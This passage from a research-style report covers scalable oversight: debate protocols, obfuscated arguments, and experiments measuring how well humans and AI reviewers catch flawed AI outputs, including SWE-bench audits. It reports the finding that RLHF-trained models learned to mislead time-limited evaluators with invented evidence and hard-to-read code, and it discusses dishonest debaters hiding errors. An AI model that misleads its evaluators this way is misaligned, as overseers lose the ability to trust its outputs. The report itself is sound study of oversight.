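4. They continue until the disputed group contains one trial, which takes ten rounds in all. The judge reads that trial and decides who was right about it.

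The judge does ten additions and reads for 15 minutes. If Alice's total is right, she can win by giving true counts throughout, wherever Bob leads the debate. If the total is wrong, at least one count will be wrong however the total is split. If Bob knows the true counts, he can follow the error down to a single trial that Alice has misjudged.

Alice must not be able to change her earlier counts when Bob gets close to the error. Irving and colleagues measured how much this kind of commitment helps in a small experiment without people. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to an image classifier that judged the debate. With six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of digits. In debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not.

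Their theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge limited to polynomial time can answer questions in P unaided, and can confirm "yes" answers to questions in NP if given certificates. With debate, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer in a polynomial number of steps if both debaters play optimally. For example, counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ one by one would require testing about 10³⁰ numbers, but a debate over the total takes 100 rounds, after which the judge tests one number.

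Optimal play means each debater always makes the best move available. In the debate over primes, Bob has to know the true count for every range he might dispute, and no computer could work out most of those counts. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. Their proposal depends on whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can settle in a particular setting.

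### What an honest debater has to compute

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. The tradeoff is that the protocols cover fewer problems. They require work that people could verify from a complete written record if they had time to judge every step, as with outputs that are checkable in principle but not in practice. In a comment on *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a co-author of the debate paper called this "the purest quantitative situation for debate".

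In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out the entire record of the work, Bob names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If the work took T steps, the honest debater needs computation proportional to about T × log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

The debaters also consult human judgement, but only by predicting what people would say, so only the judge's own questions take up human time. The plan is to use human judges during training and, once the models are in use, to trust Alice's output unless Bob reports a flaw.

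People disagree, so a second protocol treats each human judgement as a probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice excludes a study and says there is a 75% probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this estimate, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

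Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long review. The theorem limits this with a number K. If each judgement's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the final answer's probability must shift by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

Even when K is 1, the constant can be large. The published protocol has to detect an error of one part in 600 in Alice's stated probability, and by its formula, this takes about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The constants in this kind of proof are usually much larger than necessary, but a small panel would still be far too imprecise. With ten raters, the standard error of a 75% share is about 14 percentage points.

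Alice also has to write out the full record. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request, for which the coding system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In a recursive debate, like the one about the 1,024 trials, it would give details only of the disputed part. The reviewing system might claim that a function returns a wrong value, the coding system might trace the calculation, and the argument might narrow to which version of a library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

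### A flaw that neither debater can find

In recursive debate, a dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains an error somewhere, and an honest opponent may be unable to find the error even if both know it exists. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described it in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a number x that is the product of two large random primes. Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can quickly run the Miller–Rabin test and be confident that she is wrong, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice then splits the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To choose a range where she is wrong, Bob has to factor x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for numbers of this size. Here, Bob could win if the rules let him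 present the Miller–Rabin test instead of attacking Alice's argument. On a messier question, he may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but no proof that a judge could follow.

Suppose that one of 1,024 sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. In each of ten rounds, Bob guesses which half of the remaining sub-claims contains it, so his chance of ending at the false sub-claim is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the judge examines a true sub-claim and declares Alice the winner.

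The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists that there is an error he cannot find, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. The problem does not arise in the 2018 theorem, because a debater capable of optimal play would factor the number. The 2023 protocols avoid it by requiring the full record, and the honest debater has enough compute to check every step.

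### Probabilities instead of a located error

In prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each combination of answers is. Alice then picks a sub-claim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly. At the start, she also receives a reward based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's estimate, so a false answer that Bob doubts earns her little.

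In the argument with one hidden error among 1,024 sub-claims, Bob can say that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that Alice's conclusion is false, even though he considers each sub-claim 99.9% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so the sub-claim she picks will almost certainly be true, and Bob's probability for it will be off by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

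The real protocol would reach the 1,024 sub-claims through small groups, because Bob's computation grows quickly with the number of sub-claims he considers together. For a group of q, his computation includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ, which is 128 for groups of two and almost 11 billion for groups of ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, when the groups are small, Bob can on average withstand a dishonest Alice while using computation comparable to hers.

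This protection puts some honest provers at a disadvantage. Bob can also doubt many parts of a correct argument, and Alice needs a way to win when he does. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable, which means that if each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε. Here ρ is a fixed number, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

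In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that the majority do. To overturn that majority, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, which is a sixth of all the studies. If they discredited a random quarter, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if a proof has 1,024 essential steps and exactly one random step is wrong, each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong and the conclusion still fails for certain, so ρ is 1,024.

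Dividing the proof into pairs over ten levels lowers ρ to 2 at each level, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks with every level added. In a debate with d levels, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of 1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/2,048 here, while the final human judgement alone can change her reward by up to 1. Developers would probably need a very large number of debates to detect such a small advantage. The method is therefore most promising for conclusions that rest on many partly independent pieces of evidence, and least promising for long chains of reasoning.

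If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the prover's answer even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because an outside observer cannot distinguish a sound but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. The honest prover must also be able to answer every sub-question correctly. The guarantee therefore does not cover questions that an AI system can answer only through fragile arguments or through steps it could not defend individually.

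An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later became co-authors. The July 2026 version uses the definition above.

### Checking without a second debater

Debate assumes that the two systems are about equally able and that one of them argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, say these assumptions may be unrealistic and ask what a judge can verify by questioning a single AI system. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. That result requires a mathematical description of every step of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement.

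Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can work for all tasks that rely on such judgements. Roughly, if changing any single judgement would change the conclusion, the verifier has to check every judgement. The report with one decisive false claim posed the same problem.

They obtain positive results for robust tasks, whose conclusions stay the same if a small share of the judgements is wrong. If a conclusion stays the same when 5% of its judgements are wrong, a dishonest system must falsify more than 5% of them to change it. A few dozen random checks will then probably find a false one, however many judgements there are. It is harder to verify that the system asked the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. In their protocol, the system first commits to its questions and answers by sending a checksum, a short value computed from them, and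 then has to prove that each later question follows from what it committed to.

Chen and colleagues think many tasks could become robust through repetition, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps only if people make different mistakes, and it requires several times as many judgements.

### Fallible judges and imperfect debaters

These theorems prove that, under stated conditions, a judge who does little checking can reach the answer that a full check would give, but they cannot prove that people or trained models meet those conditions. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows for random variation in human judgement, but it leaves open whether the results still hold if people are consistently wrong about some questions. If a hurried judge wrongly believes that a study supports a claim, a debate that narrows to that study will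 produce the wrong winner, however well the honest side argued.

Irving and colleagues describe several ways a judge could fail. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so Alice may win by opening with a popular falsehood. The last disputed step may also be hard to understand. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729. The argument narrows to one inference about "forgetful functors", a term the judge has never met. A judge who knows basic mathematics might still see whether the inference follows, but a debater might also slip in a statement that only looks logical. In a debate of 100 statements, the judge may understand any three in a row and still lose track of the whole argument. Complexity-theoretic proofs have to assume that such failures don't happen, but experiments with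 human judges can measure them.

Debate may also fail if Alice is much more capable than Bob, because she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Developers can make the two equally strong by using the same model for both sides, although this also gives them the same blind spots. Training may not settle on honest play either. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, lose the ability to spot lies because they no longer meet any, and are then easily beaten by a system that starts lying again.

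## Experiments with evaluators who have limited time, information or help

Under the rule p × d × L > c, the value of a check depends on d, the probability that it exposes a flaw when there is one. When the check is a person reading under a deadline, researchers can estimate d only by asking people to judge outputs whose quality is already known. The same experiments also show how often evaluators reject good work, and whether an AI assistant makes them more accurate or only faster.

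### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people with little time judge a model's outputs, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about 15 minutes of reading. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and they could run their own tests. The researchers knew the right verdicts because three to five people had already answered each question without a time limit,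 and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average.

The models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. Instead, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot had usually written two or three simple tests for each program.

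Training barely increased how often the models were right, but people approved of their outputs more often:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
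| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only the items that both the untrained and the trained model got wrong. In the first row, the evaluators' judgements of the trained model were less accurate than chance. Their chance of catching a wrong answer, d, fell from 59% to 35%. If nothing else changed, a wrong answer would have to do about 1.7 times as much damage to justify the same three-minute check.

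The evaluators used the full three minutes with both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort does not explain the extra errors. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people do not explain the result either. The trained model's outputs were harder to judge. Its arguments contradicted themselves less and contained more convincing invented evidence. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code, and some incorrect programs passed all the tests that an evaluator wrote.

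The time limits were the same before and after training, so the experiment measures the effect of training, not haste. The misleading behaviour didn't depend on hurried feedback either, because the people whose judgements were used to train the first reward model had no time limit. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. Developers can do that only if they have the right answer to every training example.

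More time might have helped the evaluators only partly, since the unhurried evaluators in the experiment by Saunders and others still missed most of the critical errors. The two experiments used different materials, so comparing them can't show how many mistakes the time limit caused. To find out, researchers would have to give the same outputs to people with randomly assigned limits of, say, three minutes, 30 minutes and three hours.

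### A story the judge may not read

The passages came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. For each question in a subset labelled hard, most of the five readers who had 45 seconds with the text chose a wrong answer, while everyone with unlimited time chose the right one. These questions were selected because readers could check the answers given enough time but usually not in 45 seconds, so the subset can't be used to estimate how common such questions are.

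*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the hard questions to test debate, which the previous section described as theory. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. Two debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers and could reveal short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. Together they could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and debaters. For comparison, judges also questioned a single expert, called a consultant, whom the researchers assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time.

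Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter, so the second expert saved time and improved accuracy.

The hidden story stands in for a text that is too long to read. In both cases, the evaluator could understand the evidence but has to decide from excerpts chosen by somebody who wants a particular verdict. Michael and colleagues also penalized judges for using more time. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. For a judge who gives the right answer 80%, another round improves the score only if it raises that probability above about 83%. Without such a penalty, the debaters could keep quoting until the judge had seen the whole story.

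In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge ended the debate too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's final reasoning. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. Better debaters might avoid these oversights, but stopping too soon is the judge's decision.

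Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models and limited each transcript to 900 words. They recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who did best in a test phase. Judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In earlier work, people who could read the story had answered 89% of the hard questions correctly. Khan and colleagues consider that a low estimate for their experiment, which used only questions that every untimed reader had got right. Even so, 900 words of argument closed most of the accuracy gap between judges and readers. AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies.

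Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and having a model pick the most convincing. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were more persuasive. So on these questions, refuting a lie was easier than defending one. Irving and colleagues had said that only experiments could show whether this condition holds.

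But the evidence on AI debaters is mixed. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 debate before human judges, debate did no better than consultancy. They suggest that the model may have been too poor at arguing and deceiving, or that their instructions to it were not good enough. Khan and colleagues' later result fits that explanation, since they selected the strongest arguments from a newer model, but their judges and debate rules also differed.

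The judges' task was harder in one way than that of an evaluator who is short of time, because the text was hidden from them. Such an evaluator can still open the source anywhere, read the paragraph before a suspicious quotation, or pick eight pages at random. The judges' task was easier in two other ways. Software confirmed every quotation instantly, whereas somebody checking a report has to find and compare each passage. The judges would also have understood the story if they had read it, but a manager asked to approve a compiler change may not understand the code however much time there is. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that access to information is only one way in which future models may surpass their supervisors.

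The consultant is also unrealistic because it is wrong half the time, so judges who always agreed with it would do no better than chance. Most people who use an AI system know that it is usually right.

### When the assistant is usually right

In 2022, Bowman and others found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model answered more accurately than either the people or the model alone. This was encouraging because conversation is a very simple form of help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things that the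 model does not. However, longer conversations may simply be a sign of harder questions, and Recchia and colleagues concede that their explanation does not account for the gains on QuALITY.

In their own first study, the researchers chose subjects that most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. The researchers told them the model was right most of the time. When asked directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

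Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model by itself was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Participants ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, but they ended without it in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the model was correct. In 20 of the 72 successes, careful questioning contributed little because the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had caught the model in contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies.

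Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without, but it did help when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the second result in an analysis they had not planned, though they point out that Kenton and others reported a similar pattern in 2024 with weak AI models as judges.

The second study gave people more time and access to the web, because seven minutes of conversation with no outside sources is a severe limit. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

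Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. If everyone used the full 20 minutes, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and confirming each one can make the conclusion seem more likely to be true.

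Weak help is another part of the explanation, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Paying later participants $15 for each correct answer made little difference to their accuracy, which was still about 75%.

A separate group of ten people answered the same questions using the web but no AI, and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Individual scores were three times as spread out in this group as among people who saw the answers without the list. GPT-4's answers may have pulled weak researchers' scores up and strong researchers' scores down towards its own accuracy. The group was too small to establish that, and its members were not randomly assigned, but the two high scores suggest that a skilled searcher could find the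 right answer to most of these questions.

As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten the simplest alternative of showing people a frontier model's answer and its argument. In a partial counterexample, PhD students in the study by Huang and colleagues became much more accurate, though they were judging claims in their own specialties.

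### Faster checks of an agent's work

An AI agent that operates a web browser records every page it visits and every button it presses. A user who delegates an errand to the agent can review this record afterwards, but doing so may take more time than the errand justifies. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to present such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research.

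In the first study, participants supervised several errands at once with the standard display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One errand was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

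The second study compared three kinds of summary of an agent's finished errands: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took nearly nine minutes per errand, compared with six and a half for the other two. Each summary came with different errands, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page.

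In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record and compared this version with the standard display. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each answer.

People judged answers slightly faster with the new display, taking 221 seconds on average instead of 233. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds instead of 271. Accuracy barely changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct compared with 35. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the good answers. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

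With so few participants, the results are compatible with no time saved at all. If the saving is real, people could check about 33 answers in two hours instead of 31, and they would find slightly more errors in total without getting better at finding any particular one. Their extra confidence could cancel that gain if it leads them to skip a second look. That confidence may come partly from the checklist's green ticks. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's record, so any requirement wrongly recorded as met also got a tick.

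Many participants checked an answer by doing the task themselves in the browser. Several said they would not do this in everyday life, which suggests that people catch fewer errors outside the laboratory.

### AI reviewers with more or less effort

If people lack the time to review code, another AI model can do it, and some models have an effort setting that controls how much work they do before answering. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models in November 2026. From most to least expensive to run, they were Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Each model reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort. The patches were AI-written fixes for reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All of them had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but by a stricter standard 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The reviewers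 could read the code and run their own tests, but had no access to the web, the stricter tests or the official fixes.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches turned away (of 55) | Correct patches turned away (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 18 (33%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus | Medium | 29 (53%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus | High | 30 (55%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet | Low | 19 (35%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
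| Sonnet | Medium | 22 (40%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet | High | 28 (51%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku | Low | 12 (22%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku | Medium | 20 (36%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku | High | 27 (49%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

The counts for Sonnet and Haiku include a few reviews that ended without a usable verdict. Shen and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses only for Opus, so the results for the other two models are more tentative.

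Every model found more wrong patches at high effort than at low. At low effort, Opus gave 18 verdicts without any recorded reasoning and accepted the patch every time, including six wrong ones. Nearly all of its improvement came between low and medium, where each additional wrong patch caught cost 41 cents. At high effort, Opus caught only one more than at medium, for an additional $2.30. Haiku at high effort caught almost as many as Opus at medium for about 8% of the price, but the sample is too small to show that they are equally accurate.

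Money did not limit these reviewers. Even at the most expensive setting, a review cost 12 cents and typically took less than a minute, yet the reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Such a review still has some value. If one patch in six is wrong, as in the larger collection these came from, 83% of all patches are correct, compared with about 91% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort.

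A second reviewer adds less than the detection rates suggest. Between them, Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort rejected 34 of the 55 wrong patches: 22 that both rejected, seven that only Opus rejected, and five that only Haiku rejected. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected total would have been about 42, so some patches were evidently hard for both models.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer's comments described the defect that made it wrong. The reviewer may have dismissed a serious fault, or the stricter standard may have been too demanding. An AI model that examined the original problem reports concluded that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test checked behaviour that the report did not require. Of the other 23, Opus caught ten at low effort and 15 at high effort, a difference that could be due to chance. Some false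 alarms are also disputable, because 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches across all settings pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares.

Shen and colleagues also changed 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews were complete, using written rules that they had fixed before rescoring. Their main statistical tests had the same outcomes with the original labels. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI model review code before developers can submit it, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, they write that no setting they tested is a strong safeguard.

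Django's code is public, and Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training. It could often reproduce them from the problem report alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it recalled completely, compared with 27% when it recalled the fix only in part. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may compare a patch with the fix it remembers instead of testing whether the patch works, though problems with memorable fixes may also be harder to review. Detection rates could therefore differ on private code.

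### Short tasks in place of long ones

Researchers need to know the right verdicts to score evaluators, so they keep the tasks short. Three to five people can read a story without a time limit and agree on the answer to a question about it. Fully checking 100 reports like the invented one with 120 claims would take 3,000 hours before the first evaluator could start work. Researchers therefore choose tasks that they can check fully, then prevent evaluators from doing the same by setting a time limit or hiding the text. In the experiments with people described here, the longest task was about 20 minutes of research on one question.

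An evaluator given a question with two possible answers also knows where to look, whereas someone evaluating a long report first has to decide which claims to check. None of these experiments measured how well people make that choice. They also didn't include errors that arise only from how distant parts of a long work fit together, such as a definition whose meaning changes between two chapters.

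Errors were also much more common than they may be in practice. At least a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong in both studies by Recchia and colleagues, and half were wrong in the final study of browser agents. People who find one bad output in 50 may become less alert, or may trust the producer more after each good output. Either would make d lower than in the experiments.

Errors can also be easier to find in longer work. An evaluator who has several weeks rather than three minutes can learn the subject, consult colleagues and return to a doubtful passage the next day. The detection rates from these short tasks could therefore be too high or too low for work that takes weeks to check.

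Researchers could use longer outputs without checking them in full if they planted errors in them, much as Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the others. The share of planted errors that evaluators find is an estimate of d for errors of that kind. Errors that a capable AI system makes itself may be harder to notice, particularly if training has already removed those that evaluators tend to catch. Somebody has to check work that people have already accepted, in full, to learn how many of these errors they missed.

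## What more thorough second examinations found in work that had passed cheap checks

If 100 outputs pass a cheap check and a thorough second examination rejects 30 of them, then p, the probability of a flaw, is about 30% for work that has already passed. An evaluator can use that figure to decide whether further checking is worth its cost. Applying both checks to the same work is more informative than checking one batch cheaply and another thoroughly, because one batch might be worse. People also really relied on the first check, so researchers don't have to plant errors or impose an artificial deadline.

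The second examiner can also be wrong, so some of the 30 rejections may be mistakes. Re-examining only the accepted work also doesn't show how much good work the first check rejected. To count that, someone has to re-examine the rejected work too.

### Maintainers review patches that had passed the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that AI developers have used to measure how well their models write code. Each problem comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes automated tests that the model cannot see. Outside the benchmark, a patch enters one of these projects only if a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, agrees to merge it.

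METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these two standards. It paid four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would on any contribution, and METR did not tell them which patches came from people and which from AI.

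METR's published averages imply that out of 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests but maintainers would have merged only 23, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. Part of the gap reflects how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, since they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises the average from 23% to about 33% and reduces the gap to 24.2 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, though the corrected averages imply a little over 40%.

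The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad one. If they do accept some bad ones, the true share of bad patches is higher. The 68% also comes from a small sample, 32 acceptances out of 47, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. In that case 68% is too high, and so is the corrected gap.

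On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a version they could merge, so METR suspects that personal judgement plays a large part in the final decision. It also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. The models' corrected scores were still only about half of their test scores.

The maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to solve the problem or contained bugs, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches that had passed the tests were rejected for all three reasons. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

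Tests are supposed to catch patches that don't work, so if a maintainer rejects a patch for that reason after it passed, the tests missed something. But tests aren't designed to measure whether code is easy to read and maintain. This may partly explain why the maintainers rejected a larger share than the one in six that failed a stricter standard in the collection Shen and colleagues drew on, although the projects and models there were different.

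The corrected gap METR found also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's. Reviewers inside companies may apply different standards.

METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after feedback. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, though METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

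Even so, the choice of standard has a large effect on estimates of what a model can do. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when its solutions were graded by the tests and eight minutes when they were graded by the maintainers. METR warns that the problems vary too little in length for precise estimates, but considers the large difference well supported.

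METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. METR had not picked these patches at random, and an audit of the benchmark's hardest problems gave a much less favourable picture of the tests.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team re-examined every flaw they reported. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 of them, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 26, the tests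 checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

In one problem, the task is to add support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description. A model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails immediately.

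These problems had already passed one round of human screening. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. Even if all 362 problems outside the audit are sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

OpenAI's minimum is well above an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, even though that estimate was meant as an upper bound. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) looked at 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand, judging them strictly to avoid an underestimate, and found 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to problems that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%.

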